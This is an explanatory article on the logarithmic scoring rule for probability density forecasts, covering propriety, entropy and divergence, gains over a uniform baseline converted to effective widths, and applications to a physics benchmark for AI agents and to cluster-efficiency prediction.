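# The log score for probability density forecasts, and what a gain over a uniform baseline means

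## What a density forecast is and why the logarithm scores it honestly

A density forecast is a full probability distribution for a number that nobody yet knows, such as tomorrow's temperature at an airport or next month's return on a share. It gives more information than a point forecast, which names a single value, or an interval forecast, which names a range and the chance of landing in it. Once the number is known, a scoring rule combines the forecast and the outcome into a single score. The log score is the logarithm of the density that the forecaster had placed on the value that occurred. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) call it arguably the most popular and important rule of its kind in their review, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*.

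Meteorologists, epidemiologists, seismologists and economists all use the log score, though they differ on its name, its sign and the base of the logarithm. They often report it as a gain over a simple reference forecast, such as one that spreads probability evenly over a range. Interpreting such a gain correctly requires a little theory, starting with the density.

### Probability per unit

Suppose a forecaster thinks a train journey will take between 40 and 70 minutes and has no reason to favour any part of that range. The total probability of 1 is spread evenly over 30 minutes, so each minute holds 1/30, or about 0.033. This is the density, measured in probability per minute, just as population density is measured in people per square kilometre. Multiplying the density by the width of a range gives the probability of that range, so the chance of a journey between 50 and 53 minutes is 3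 × 1/30, or 10%. Where the density varies, the probability of a range is the area under the curve across it, and the total area is always 1.

A density can exceed 1 because it is not a probability. Expressed in hours, the same forecast for the train covers half an hour and has a density of 2 per hour, even though the forecaster's opinion has not changed.

### The score and its average

Write q for the forecast density and y for the outcome. Then

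log score = ln q(y)

The flat forecast scores ln(0.0333) = −3.40 for any journey inside its range. A second forecaster states a bell curve (a normal distribution) centred on 55 minutes with a standard deviation of 5. Its density peaks at 0.080 per minute, which would earn −2.53, and an outcome z standard deviations from the centre earns z²/2 less than that. Let three journeys take 52, 57 and 68 minutes. The bell curve scores −2.71, −2.61 and −5.91, an average of −3.74. It beat the flat forecast on two days out of three and lost overall, because 68 minutes lay 2.6 standard deviations out. (Three journeys are of course far too few to judge anyone by.)

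Switching from minutes to hours raises each of these scores by ln 60, or 4.09. The flat forecast now averages 0.69 and the bell curve 0.35. The difference is still 0.34. A log score therefore can't be interpreted without its unit of measurement, but the difference between two forecasts' scores on the same outcomes is the same in any unit.

With n forecasts, each with its own density, the quantity to report is

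average log score = (1/n) × [ln q₁(y₁) + ln q₂(y₂) + … + ln qₙ(yₙ)]

The sum of the log scores is the log-likelihood, which Dawid, Musio and Ventura (2014), in *Minimum Scoring Rule Inference*, describe as the most popular tool for estimating the parameters of a model. The maximum likelihood estimate is the parameter value that makes this sum largest. The average log score of a set of forecasts is therefore a log-likelihood divided by n. It is usually called an out-of-sample log-likelihood, because each density must come before its outcome. Scoring a model on the same data used to fit it gives a flattering figure, since the fitting raised that same score.

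### Nats, bits and signs

Natural logarithms give scores in nats, and logarithms to base 2 give scores in bits. One bit is ln 2 nats, or about 0.693 nats. A forecast that scores one bit higher than another on an outcome assigned twice the density to that outcome, and a lead of one nat means it assigned about 2.718 times the density.

Bits come from communication theory, and Roulston gives the standard story in *The Logarithmic Scoring Rule a.k.a. "ignorance"*. Alice sits in a closed room while Bob, outside, watches the weather and reports it to her. If they have agreed on a forecast beforehand, they can also agree on a code with short messages for likely weather and long ones for unlikely weather. The best code uses on average −log₂ f bits for an outcome of probability f, so Bob needs three bits to report weather with a forecast probability of 1/8. A better forecast means shorter messages.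 Meteorologists call this quantity "ignorance" because it measures the information Alice still lacks when she has only the forecast.

The same reasoning applies to densities if Bob rounds his readings. A reading y rounded to a small width δ has a probability of about q(y) × δ, so its logarithm is ln q(y) + ln δ. The term ln δ is the same for every forecaster, so it cancels when we compare two of them.

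The ignorance score has a minus sign in front, so lower is better. Waghmare and Ziegel use the same sign, as does the documentation of current forecasting software, such as *The theory of proper scoring rules* from scoringrules. By contrast, Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, treat the score as a reward to maximise. Waghmare and Ziegel concede that a score with the minus sign is really a loss, but add that "it is not in our power to change the naming convention". The choice of sign doesn't change how forecasts rank. All scores below are in nats, with higher better, and figures published in another form have been converted.

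### Why not score by the density itself?

If the score were simply the density placed on the outcome, with no logarithm, forecasters could expect to score higher by misreporting their beliefs. Suppose a forecaster believes that the journey has a 60% chance of taking 50 to 60 minutes, a 20% chance of 40 to 50 and a 20% chance of 60 to 70, evenly spread within each band. The honest densities are 0.06 per minute in the middle band and 0.02 in the outer ones. Given these beliefs, the expected score for reporting them honestly is 0.6 × 0.06 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.044. The expected scores for other reports, given the same beliefs, are as follows.

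| Reported chance of 50–60 minutes (the rest split evenly) | Expected density at the outcome | Expected log of that density |
|---|---|---|
| 33% (flat forecast) | 0.033 | −3.40 |
| 60% (honest) | 0.044 | −3.25 |
| 90% | 0.056 | −3.56 |
| 100% | 0.060 | minus infinity |

A forecaster scored by the reported density at the outcome does best on average by claiming certainty, even if they privately think there is a 40% chance of being wrong. This holds generally because the expected score is the average of the forecaster's true density, weighted by the reported one, which cannot exceed the true density's highest value. The forecaster reaches that value by putting all the reported probability at the peak. From reports made under this rule, we could learn where each forecaster thinks the most likely value lies, but not how sure they are.

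Yes-or-no forecasts have the same problem. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a page of teaching notes by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, includes it as an exercise. If the penalty is the absolute difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), the best report is 1 whenever the true probability is above one half and 0 whenever it is below. This penalty is equivalent to rewarding forecasters by the probability they gave to the actual result. Under either rule, a forecaster who thinks rain is 60% likely does best by reporting 100%.

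Under the log score, the honest forecast in the table scores best. The quadratic score also rewards honesty. It equals twice the density at the outcome minus the integral of the squared density, which is a penalty for concentration. In the train example, the honest forecast has an expected quadratic score of 0.044, and the falsely certain one only 0.020. But the penalty depends on the whole forecast, including its density at values that did not occur, whereas the log score needs only the density at the outcome.

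### Honesty as a requirement

According to Waghmare and Ziegel, the meteorologist Glenn Brier was the first to look for a scoring rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play", in 1950. The statistician I. J. Good proposed the log score in a 1952 paper, *Rational decisions*. In *Convexity and incentive design*, a set of lecture notes for economists, Border credits Good with the proof that the log score works and admits finding Brier's argument hard to follow.

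In 1956, John McCarthy set out the general requirement that a payment rule should lead a forecaster to announce the probabilities he actually holds. McCarthy (1981), in a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, recalled his example of a client who pays a weatherman according to the probabilities he announced and the weather that followed. McCarthy also wanted the weatherman to run whatever experiments the client would have run, given their costs. His solution was in effect to sell the weatherman the client's business, along with a fair side bet on the weather. The 1956 paper described the general form of all payment rules that encourage honest forecasts, but did not prove the result. Hendrickson and Buehler published a proof in 1971.

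This requirement is now called propriety. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster's expected score, calculated from their own beliefs, is highest when they report those beliefs. It is strictly proper if no other report does as well. Border notes that a rule that pays everyone the same fixed sum is proper but not strictly proper, because it gives nobody a reason to be honest. The definition assumes that forecasters care only about their expected score.

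### The proof

The log score is strictly proper, and the proof needs only one fact about logarithms:

ln x ≤ x − 1 for every x > 0, with equality only at x = 1

This holds because the gap x − 1 − ln x falls until x = 1, where it is zero, and rises afterwards. Its slope is 1 − 1/x, which is negative below x = 1 and positive above it.

Now let p be the density the forecaster believes and q the density they report. At any value y where p(y) is above zero, put the ratio q(y)/p(y) in place of x:

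ln q(y) − ln p(y) ≤ q(y)/p(y) − 1

Multiply both sides by p(y), which is positive and so preserves the inequality:

p(y) ln q(y) − p(y) ln p(y) ≤ q(y) − p(y)

Then integrate over all the values y that the forecaster thinks possible. On the left, the integral of p ln q is the expected log score of the report q, and the integral of p ln p is the expected log score of an honest report. On the right, p integrates to 1, and q integrates to 1 at most (less, if the report wastes probability on values the forecaster thinks impossible). So the right-hand side is zero or negative, and

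expected score of q − expected score of p ≤ 0

No report has a higher expected score than the honest one. Another report q can tie only if q/p equals 1 wherever p is positive, which makes the two forecasts the same except perhaps at isolated points that carry no probability. This assumes that the honest expected score is finite. The same argument holds for discrete outcomes, with sums in place of integrals.

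We can check this with the train forecaster who reports 90% instead of 60%. The ratio q/p is 1.5 in the middle band and 0.25 in the outer ones. The average of q/p − 1 is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.75 = 0. The average of ln(q/p) is 0.6 × 0.405 − 0.4 × 1.386 = −0.31, which is the gap between the honest row and the 90% row in the table.

The same proof works if p is the distribution that the outcomes really follow, rather than the forecaster's belief. In that case, a forecaster who states p will, in the long run, outscore anyone who states a different distribution. The log score therefore favours accuracy as well as honesty. The two are different because a forecaster can honestly state a belief that is wrong.

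### Entropy and divergence

The proof shows that a wrong forecast has a lower expected log score than a perfect forecast, which matches the true density. The difference is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the perfect forecast's expected score is the negative of the true density's differential entropy.

The differential entropy of a density p is the expected value of minus its own logarithm:

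h(p) = −∫ p(y) ln p(y) dy

The entropy of a density measures how spread out the outcome is. A flat density of width w has entropy ln w, and a bell curve with standard deviation σ has entropy ln σ + 1.42, so halving the spread of either lowers the entropy by 0.69 nats, or one bit. Unlike the entropy of a list of separate outcomes, the entropy of a density can be negative and depends on the unit of measurement. The train forecaster's honest density has an entropy of 3.25 nats in minutes and −0.84 in hours.

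The Kullback-Leibler divergence of a forecast q from the truth p is the expected logarithm of the ratio between them:

D(p‖q) = ∫ p(y) ln [p(y)/q(y)] dy

The divergence is never negative, by the proof above, and is zero only when q matches p. Changing the unit multiplies p and q by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same and the divergence does not depend on the unit.

To connect the two quantities, split the logarithm of the forecast density:

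ln q(y) = ln p(y) − ln [p(y)/q(y)]

Take the expected value of each term when outcomes follow p. The left side becomes the expected log score, and the terms on the right become −h(p) and −D(p‖q). Hence

expected log score of q = −h(p) − D(p‖q)

Most of what one can say about log scores follows from this line. The entropy belongs to the quantity being forecast, and no skill can remove it. The divergence is the forecaster's own shortfall. In the train example the ceiling is −3.25. The flat forecast has a divergence of 0.15 and scores −3.40, and the 90% forecast has a divergence of 0.31 and scores −3.56. (A forecaster who learns something relevant before each outcome faces a higher ceiling, which the conditional entropy sets.)

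Waghmare and Ziegel show that every scoring rule splits in this way into an entropy and a divergence. For the log score, these are the Shannon entropy and the Kullback-Leibler divergence. They also warn that two proper rules can rank a pair of imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. Propriety guarantees only that the true distribution scores best on average, so choosing the log score means choosing the Kullback-Leibler divergence as the measure of how wrong a forecast is.

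Suppose the forecast and the true distribution are both bell curves, and the true standard deviation is 5 minutes. A forecast with the right centre but a standard deviation of 2.5 minutes loses 0.81 nats per outcome on average, while one with a standard deviation of 10 minutes loses 0.32. Overconfidence by a factor of two therefore loses about two and a half times as much as underconfidence by the same factor. A forecast with the right spread but a centre 5 minutes off loses 0.50 nats. A standard deviation that is 10% too narrow loses only 0.012 nats, so we should expect differences of a few hundredths of a nat among competent forecasters, and these differences can be real.

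The entropy term also explains why average scores from different problems do not compare. Border's example is the television weatherman whom Steve Martin plays in the film *L.A. Story*, who can forecast days ahead because the weather in Los Angeles is always perfect. Such a forecaster would have a splendid log score and no skill to speak of. When two forecasters face the same outcomes, though, the entropy is common to both and cancels:

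expected lead of q₁ over q₂ = D(p‖q₂) − D(p‖q₁)

Nobody needs to know p to estimate the left-hand side. One subtracts one average score from the other.

### Why logarithms suit a run of forecasts

Forecasters usually issue many forecasts in a row, and each can depend on earlier outcomes, as when Tuesday's density depends on Monday's outcome. The product of Monday's density at Monday's outcome and Tuesday's density at Tuesday's outcome is the joint density that the forecaster gave to the pair. The same holds for any number of days, even if the days are not independent. Because logarithms turn products into sums, the total log score over the whole run is the logarithm of the joint density that the forecaster gave to all the outcomes. The total is therefore the same whether one scores the days singly or a week at a time.

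Small average differences therefore add up. If one forecaster outscores another by an average of 0.05 nats over 200 forecasts, the total lead is 10 nats, which means the first forecaster gave the observed outcomes a joint density about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times as high. Bayesian statisticians call that ratio a Bayes factor and use it to compare models.

Roulston explains the log score in terms of betting, for forecasts over a list of possible outcomes. A casino sets fair odds from its own probabilities g and takes no cut, so a winning stake on an outcome returns 1/g times the money. A gambler with probabilities f who wants the fastest long-run growth should split the whole stake across the outcomes in proportion to f, a strategy known as Kelly betting. The gambler's money is then multiplied by f/g for the outcome that occurs, and the logarithm of this factor is the gambler's log score minus the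 casino's. In the case above, the gambler would end up with 22,000 times the opening stake if the casino did not change its odds in response.

### No floor

The logarithm of a number close to zero is a large negative number, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the score for a bad miss has no lower limit. Gneiting and Raftery allow scores of minus infinity, and one such score makes the average over any number of forecasts minus infinity too. In Roulston's two stories, Bob has no code for weather that the forecast ruled out, and the gambler loses everything because he put no money on it.

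The penalty can be severe even when it is finite. If the forecast is the bell curve centred on 55 minutes with a standard deviation of 5, and the train breaks down one day and takes 100 minutes, the outcome lies nine standard deviations from the centre and the forecast scores −43. That day alone lowers the average score over a hundred journeys by about 0.4 nats, more than the whole penalty for stating a standard deviation twice too wide. Waghmare and Ziegel criticise the score for penalising a forecast harshly whenever its density at the outcome is too low, however close the rest of the forecast lies to the outcome.

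A forecaster can protect against such a low score by mixing the bell curve, at 99% weight, with a flat density from 0 to 300 minutes, at 1%. On an ordinary day the mixture lowers the score by at most 0.01 nats. On the day of the breakdown it scores −10.3, where the bell curve alone scored −43. The mixture is also an honest forecast, because trains do break down, and a density that nearly rules out a 100-minute journey does not describe well what anyone believed.

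Densities have no upper limit either, which lets forecasters exploit rounded data. If the railway records times only to the whole minute, a forecaster who knows nothing about the train can put a very narrow spike of density on each whole minute and get as high a score as they like. The organiser can prevent this by scoring the probability of the recorded minute, which is the area under the density across that minute.

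## A number between 0 and 1: the zero of the scale and the effective width

A log score depends on the unit of measurement, as the train forecasts in minutes and hours showed. Quantities that must lie between 0 and 1, such as a share of the vote, avoid this difficulty because everybody measures them on the same scale. Suppose a forecaster states a density for the Yes share in each of a long series of local referendums. The referendums are invented, so we can fix what the forecaster knows and calculate every score exactly.

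### The uniform forecast scores zero

A forecaster with no information about a referendum might spread the probability evenly from 0 to 1. A total probability of 1 over a range of length 1 has a density of 1 everywhere, and ln 1 = 0. The uniform forecast therefore scores 0 whether the Yes share turns out to be 0.07, 0.52 or 0.98. (With a minus sign in front, the score is still 0. The documentation of scoringrules uses this very case, with an outcome of 0.4, as its example of a uniform forecast.)

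The uniform baseline scores 0 on this range, so any other forecast's log score is also its gain over the baseline. A positive score means the forecaster put a density above 1 on the outcome. The density has to average 1 across the range, so raising it in one place means lowering it somewhere else.

On a range of width W, the uniform density is 1/W and its score is −ln W. If the forecaster works in percentage points, W is 100 and the uniform forecast scores −4.61. To get the zero back, subtract the lower end of the range from the outcome and divide by W, so that a train journey of 52 minutes on the range from 40 to 70 becomes 0.4. Each unit of the new scale covers W of the old units, so it holds W times as much probability, and

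log score on the unit range = log score in the original units + ln W

The bell curve that averaged −3.74 over three train journeys averages −0.34 when the range is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, which is how far it scored below the flat forecast. If a quantity has no natural limits, someone has to choose the range, and choosing a wider one raises the score of the same forecast.

A single score below zero may be bad luck, but a long-run average below zero is not. Put the uniform forecast in place of q₂ in the earlier formula for the lead of one forecaster over another:

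expected gain of q = D(p‖uniform) − D(p‖q)

A forecaster who states the true density p has no shortfall D(p‖q), so their expected gain over the uniform baseline is D(p‖uniform), which is never negative. Equivalently, a density on a range of width W has an entropy of at most ln W, and the uniform density reaches that limit. *A Probabilistic Upper Bound on Differential Entropy* cites this result as well known. Hard questions can therefore lower a well-calibrated forecaster's average towards zero, but not below it. A negative average over many questions is a sign of miscalibration.

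In a 2023 analysis of a tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus, Open Philanthropy counted a forecast as better than chance if its log score was above zero. About 70% of the predictions standing when the questions closed scored above zero.

### From a gain to a width

Few people have a feel for what 1.3 nats is worth, but a gain converts into a width on the original scale. Imagine a forecaster who names an interval of width w, spreads all the probability evenly across it, and never misses. The density at the outcome is always 1/w, so the score is always −ln w. The uniform forecast on the full range scores −ln W. Hence

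gain = ln W − ln w = ln (W/w)

and solving for w gives

effective width = W × e^(−gain)

This is the width of the flat, never-missed interval that would earn the same average. Any forecaster's average gain has an effective width, whatever shape the forecasts took. On the unit range, W is 1:

| Gain (nats) | Effective width | The same width centred on an even split |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.905 | 4.8% to 95.2% |
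| 0.5 | 0.607 | 19.7% to 80.3% |
| 0.693 (one bit) | 0.500 | 25% to 75% |
| 1 | 0.368 | 31.6% to 68.4% |
| 2 | 0.135 | 43.2% to 56.8% |
| 3 | 0.050 | 47.5% to 52.5% |

A gain of 0.1 nats is equivalent to ruling out about a tenth of the range and knowing nothing else. Each further nat divides the effective width by 2.718, and each further bit halves it. A negative gain means that the forecaster would have scored better with the uniform forecast. The effective width is then larger than the range (1.65 for a gain of −0.5), so it doesn't correspond to any actual interval between 0 and 1.

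Campbell (1966), in *Exponential Entropy as a Measure of Extent of a Distribution*, proposed e^h, where h is the entropy of a density, as a measure of how far the distribution extends. For a uniform density, e^h equals the range, and if we multiply the outcome by a positive constant, e^h changes by the same factor. Unlike entropy, e^h can't be negative, which is why Yang (2023), in *Derivative based global sensitivity analysis and its entropic link*, takes exponentials when ranking the uncertain inputs of engineering models.

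Campbell's extent describes a distribution, and the effective width describes a forecaster's record. They are equal when the forecaster states the true density p, because the expected log score is then −h(p). For any other forecast q, the divergence comes in as well:

effective width = e^h(p) × e^D(p‖q)

So a forecaster who loses 0.1 nats to miscalibration has an effective width about 10% larger than the information would have allowed.

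### An interval that sometimes misses

If the forecaster spreads all the probability evenly between 0.4 and 0.6, the density there is 1/0.2 = 5, the gain is ln 5 = 1.61, and the effective width is 0.2, the same as the width of the interval. But a single referendum with a Yes share of 0.63 would make the average gain minus infinity.

A more cautious forecaster puts 90% of the probability evenly between 0.4 and 0.6 and spreads the other 10% evenly over the rest of the range. The densities are

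- inside: 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, with a log score of 1.50
- outside: 0.1/0.8 = 0.125, with a log score of −2.08

If the forecast is calibrated, nine outcomes in ten fall inside, and the average gain is 0.9 × 1.50 − 0.1 × 2.08 = 1.15. The effective width is e^(−1.15) = 0.32.

Admitting a one-in-ten chance of a miss has widened the effective interval by more than half. About 0.33 of the 0.46 nats lost is the entropy from not knowing in advance whether the outcome will fall inside the interval. The other 0.14 arises because the region outside is four times as wide as the region inside, so even a forecaster who knew the outcome would be a miss would be less sure of its location than one who knew it would be a hit.

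Claiming more confidence would not recover the loss. If outcomes still fall inside nine times in ten, a forecaster who states 99% scores slightly better on each hit, at 1.60, but scores −4.38 on each miss, for an average of 1.00. Stating 99.9% lowers the average to 0.78. Stating 70% is too cautious and gives an average of 1.03.

### Bell curves

Most forecasters state something smoother than a block. For a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the log score of an outcome z standard deviations from the centre is

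−ln (σ√(2π)) − z²/2

If the forecasts are calibrated, z² averages 1, so the average score is −ln (σ√(2π)) − 1/2. Changing the sign and taking the exponential gives

effective width = σ√(2πe) = 4.13σ

which is also the extent that Campbell gives for a normal distribution. With a standard deviation of 0.05, or five percentage points, the gain is 1.58 and the effective width is 0.207. An interval of that width around the centre reaches 2.07 standard deviations to each side and holds 96% of the probability.

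A gain can also be converted back into a standard deviation. If calibrated bell-curve forecasts of equal width have a gain of 1 on the unit range, their standard deviation is 0.368/4.13 = 0.089. For a gain of 2, it is 0.033.

All this assumes that the bell curve fits inside the range. If a forecaster expects a village's Yes share to be 0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.05, a plain bell curve puts 16% of its probability below zero, where no outcome can fall. Cutting the curve off at zero and scaling up what remains adds 0.17 nats to the score, whatever the outcome.

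### Stating the wrong spread

Now suppose that the forecaster's errors really do have a standard deviation of 0.05 and are centred on zero, but the forecaster states some other standard deviation s. Then z² averages (0.05/s)² instead of 1, and

expected gain = −ln (s√(2π)) − (0.05/s)²/2

The last column of the table gives the gain that the forecaster would expect if the stated spread were right.

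| Stated standard deviation | Average gain | Effective width | Gain the forecaster expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | −0.13 | 1.14 | 2.49 |
| 0.025 | 0.77 | 0.46 | 2.27 |
| 0.05 (correct) | 1.58 | 0.21 | 1.58 |
| 0.10 | 1.26 | 0.28 | 0.88 |
| 0.15 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.48 |

As in the train example, halving the stated spread lowers the expected score more than doubling it does. The overconfident forecaster knows enough to achieve an effective width of 0.21 and believes the width is 0.10, but gets the expected score of a calibrated forecaster with a width of 0.46. If the stated spread is 0.02, anyone who takes the densities at face value would do better with the uniform baseline.

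The asymmetry arises because the score depends on z². Halving the stated spread doubles the height of the curve, which adds 0.69 nats to the score, but it also quadruples the average of z², which subtracts 1.5. Doubling the spread lowers the score by 0.69 through the height of the curve and raises it by 0.375 through the smaller z². The paper *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) shows the same pattern in a chart of the score against the stated standard deviation.

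The direction of this asymmetry depends on the distribution family. In *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025) prove that understating the spread worsens the score more than overstating it by the same factor for the normal, exponential, Laplace and several other families. The direction reverses for the inverse gamma family. Overstating is also worse for the shape parameters of the beta distribution, a common choice for quantities between 0 and 1.

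A beta distribution shows why. Suppose that Yes shares are actually uniform, so both shape parameters are 1. A forecaster who doubles the first parameter states a density of 2x at a share of x and loses 0.31 nats on average. A forecaster who halves it states 1/(2√x) and loses 0.19 nats. The density 2x approaches zero at shares near zero, where outcomes still occur, while 1/(2√x) never drops below one half. In both examples, the larger loss comes from putting too little density where outcomes fall. Whether that means setting a parameter too high or too low depends on the distribution family.

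Buchweitz and colleagues also compared rankings of teams in the Covid-19 Forecast Hub, a collection of epidemic forecasts. Teams with relatively flat forecasts generally ranked at least as high by the log score as by the CRPS, another proper score. For bell curves, the CRPS penalizes a spread that is too narrow less heavily.

A forecaster who is unsure of their own accuracy should therefore lean towards a wider curve. Suppose the true standard deviation is equally likely to be 0.025 or 0.10. A bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05, twice the first value and half the second, has an expected gain of 1.01. The best single bell curve has a standard deviation of 0.073 and an expected gain of 1.20. This wider curve reflects the forecaster's belief, which is an equal mixture of the narrow and wide curves and also has a standard deviation of 0.073. Stating the full mixture gives an even higher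 expected gain.

### What the width leaves out

The probability contained in an interval of the effective width depends on the forecast's shape. Placed around the centre, the interval holds 100% of the probability for a flat forecast, 96% for a bell curve and about 92% for the forecast with 90% between 0.4 and 0.6. For calibrated bell curves, an effective width of 0.2 therefore means roughly that the forecaster was usually right to within 0.1 either way, but this doesn't hold for every shape. Anyone who needs an interval with a stated chance of containing the outcome should ask for one directly, as influenza forecasters came to do.

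Campbell gives an example in which the effective width is far smaller than any interval that holds most of the probability. Half the probability lies in a very narrow spike next to 0, and the other half is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. If the spike is 0.00005 wide, the density is 10,000 in the spike and 1 in the upper half. The average gain is then half of ln 10,000, or 4.61, and the effective width is 0.01. Yet no interval of width 0.01 contains more than about half of the probability. Campbell concluded that the measure reacts too strongly to sharp peaks. A small effective width guarantees only that some region holds a lot of probability for its size.

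Another problem is that a forecast with two peaks can have the same effective width as a forecast with one. Suppose that a court will decide on the eve of a referendum whether to strike out a popular clause. The forecaster thinks the Yes share is equally likely to be between 0.2 and 0.3 or between 0.7 and 0.8. The density is 5 in both ranges, so the gain is 1.61 and the effective width is 0.2, the combined length of the two ranges. The single block from 0.4 to 0.6 has the same gain and effective width. But for the two-peaked forecast, the shortest single interval with a 95% chance of containing the outcome is 0.59 wide, and most of it consists of values the forecaster has ruled out.

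Averaging over many forecasts hides differences between them too. If a forecaster gains 3 nats on one referendum and nothing on the next, the average gain is 1.5, with an effective width of 0.22. The separate widths are 0.05 and 1. Their ordinary average is 0.52, but 0.22 is their geometric mean, the square root of their product. If we plot the pair of results as a point in a unit square, the two forecasts together confine the point to a strip of 0.05 by 1, which has the same area as a square with sides of 0.22. Campbell derives e^h similarly, using long sequences of independent events.

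The geometric mean gives a lot of weight to narrow forecasts, so a forecaster can get a small effective width by being very precise about a few easy referendums and vague about the rest. It therefore helps to see the individual scores as well as the average.

### Sharpness without the outcomes

The log score combines how concentrated the forecasts were, which statisticians call sharpness, with how well they matched the outcomes, and a user may want to know these separately. Syrjänen (2025), in *A Measure of Predictive Sharpness for Probabilistic Models*, proposes a number for sharpness alone, running from 0 for a uniform forecast to 1 for a forecast that puts all its probability on a single point. On the unit range, it can be computed by cutting the range into thin slices and rearranging them so that the density rises from left to right. The number is then twice the average position of the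 probability, minus 1. A uniform density has an average position of 0.5, which gives 0.

A flat interval of width w has a sharpness of 1 − w, so the block from 0.4 to 0.6 has a sharpness of 0.8. The two-peaked forecast has the same sharpness, because rearranging the slices discards their location, as does computing the entropy.

No outcome enters the calculation, and the three bell-curve forecasters show what follows from that:

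| Stated standard deviation (true value 0.05) | Sharpness | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| 0.05 | 0.84 | 1.58 |
| 0.10 | 0.68 | 1.26 |

The overconfident forecaster has the highest sharpness but the lowest gain. Syrjänen does not offer sharpness as a scoring rule and says that it needs to be paired with a check on calibration. One of Syrjänen's examples is a bell curve whose standard deviation is 0.025 of the range, the same as the overconfident forecaster's. Its sharpness is 0.92 and its divergence from the uniform is 2.27 nats, which is the gain the forecaster expected but did not get.

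The bounded scale is easier to read at a glance, but it compresses differences among sharp forecasts. Making that bell curve ten times narrower raises the sharpness only from 0.920 to 0.992, while the gain available to a calibrated forecaster rises by 2.30 nats. Forecasts with different shapes can also have almost the same divergence from the uniform but different sharpness. Syrjänen compares a flat forecast over half the range with a bell curve whose standard deviation is an eighth of the range. Their divergences are 0.693 and 0.696 nats, but their sharpness is 0.50 and 0.61.

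### Measurements scored against a known truth

A physicist who reports a measured value with an uncertainty has in effect stated a bell curve, and we can grade that curve with the log score if we know the true value. *HEP-Ex-Bench* (Novák, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to grade AI agents, which are language models that can write and run programs on their own. Its four tasks come from particle physics at the Large Hadron Collider, and one is to measure the mass of the Higgs boson.

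Nobody knows the true mass in real collision data, so the team simulates datasets, called sealed worlds, and hides the mass used in each. An agent has up to 7.5 hours to develop an analysis program on a public dataset, and the program then runs unchanged on the sealed worlds. An agent that simply repeats the published mass of about 125 GeV will be badly wrong in a world where the mass is 115 GeV.

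For each world, the program returns a value and an uncertainty σ. Let z be the error divided by σ. With the sign turned so that higher is better, the score is

gain over the expert = ln (σ_expert/σ) − (z² − 1)/2

This is the difference between two bell-curve log scores. The baseline is a human expert's analysis of the same world instead of a uniform density. The formula sets the expert's z² to 1, which assumes exact calibration. An agent gains by stating a smaller uncertainty, but only if its errors shrink to match. If it states the same uncertainty as the expert, an error of two stated uncertainties puts it 1.5 nats below the baseline, and an error of three puts it 4 nats below.

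If a program returns no measurement, the benchmark uses a form of the no-information baseline. It scores the program as if it had reported the task's nominal value, with the spread of the permitted values as its uncertainty. For the Higgs mass, the penalty is about 4.5 nats. If a result isn't bell-shaped, the benchmark scores the full density at the true value. It also finds the bell curve with the same entropy h, using the 4.13 conversion in reverse: the curve's standard deviation is e^h divided by √(2πe).

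Novák and colleagues average over the worlds, deduct for errors that all the worlds share and for faults of method, and report e^(2 × gain) as a percentage. Without the deductions, e^gain is the expert's effective width divided by the agent's. They square it because the uncertainty of a measurement shrinks with the square root of the amount of data. A score of 50% therefore means the agent did as well as the expert would have done with half the data. With no deductions, a score of 60% would put an agent 0.26 nats behind the expert, with an effective width 29% larger.

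Of the eleven models tested, Gemini 4 Argon had the highest overall score at 60%, followed by GPT 6 Astra at 38% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 31%. Scores varied widely between attempts. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 49% on the Higgs task, but its best attempt reached 89%.

The team also tested the benchmark with deliberately flawed submissions to the Higgs task. One that tripled its stated uncertainties kept 88% of the expert's score, and one that understated them kept 34%. The log score's own penalties are much harsher. By the formula above, a calibrated analysis would fall to 27% if it tripled its uncertainties and to 0.3% if it divided them by three. The flawed submissions lost less because the benchmark in this task takes the value and uncertainty from the agent's underlying statistical model, not from its report. A separate check compares the report with the model and would cut the score to a third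 for a threefold understatement.

Real agents mostly erred towards overconfidence. Their uncertainties were often as small as the expert's, but their errors exceeded the stated uncertainties far more often than they fell short of them. In calibrating jet energies, many attempts were more precise than the expert analysis but lost more score through large errors than they gained from precision. Six attempts, all by Gemini 4 Argon, beat the expert there. Their corrections to the energy scale were about as close to the truth as the expert's, and their uncertainties were about half as large. The expert's uncertainties were wider than these simulated worlds required.

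## Predicting a computer cluster's efficiency: the score as negative conditional entropy

The referendum examples took the forecaster's information as given. In practice, forecasters work from inputs that limit how well anyone using them can score. *Performance Prediction for Large Systems via Text-to-Text Regression* (Akhauri, Lewandowski and colleagues, 2025) studies a case with unusually rich inputs, in which a language model reads a long text description of a computer cluster and predicts how efficiently the cluster will run.

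### The task and the results

Google uses a system called Borg to assign computing jobs to machines. A cluster's efficiency is the work it does per unit of computing resource, measured in millions of instructions per second. Google can calculate this on a simulated copy of the cluster, but each run takes 1 to 18 hours. A model that predicts the result almost instantly would let engineers try many more scheduler settings.

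Each input is a text file that gives the cluster's name and location, the time window, the scheduler's settings, the mix of machines, and measurements of how particular jobs perform on particular machines. The job measurements average 268,000 characters, and everything else comes to fewer than 2,000. In a plain-language account, *Simulating large systems with Regression Language Models*, Akhauri and Song (2025) write that a full description can reach a million tokens (the word fragments and symbols that a language model reads). The team therefore puts the most important facts first and cuts off the end.

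The default model reads 2,048 tokens and has about 60 million parameters, which is very small for a language model. It starts from random weights and never trains on ordinary English. The data come from the 40 clusters with the widest spread of efficiency. Each cluster provides 28,000 to 56,000 pairs of description and outcome per month. The team split the pairs at random into 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing.

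The rank correlation between predicted and actual efficiency averaged 0.9 across the clusters and reached 0.99 on the best. The mean squared error was about 100 times lower than "tabular" methods could achieve. The tabular figure is a lower bound on the error of any method that uses only the scheduler settings. The team calculated it by grouping outcomes with identical settings and measuring the variance within each group. Models trained on other clusters adapted well to a new one from 512 examples.

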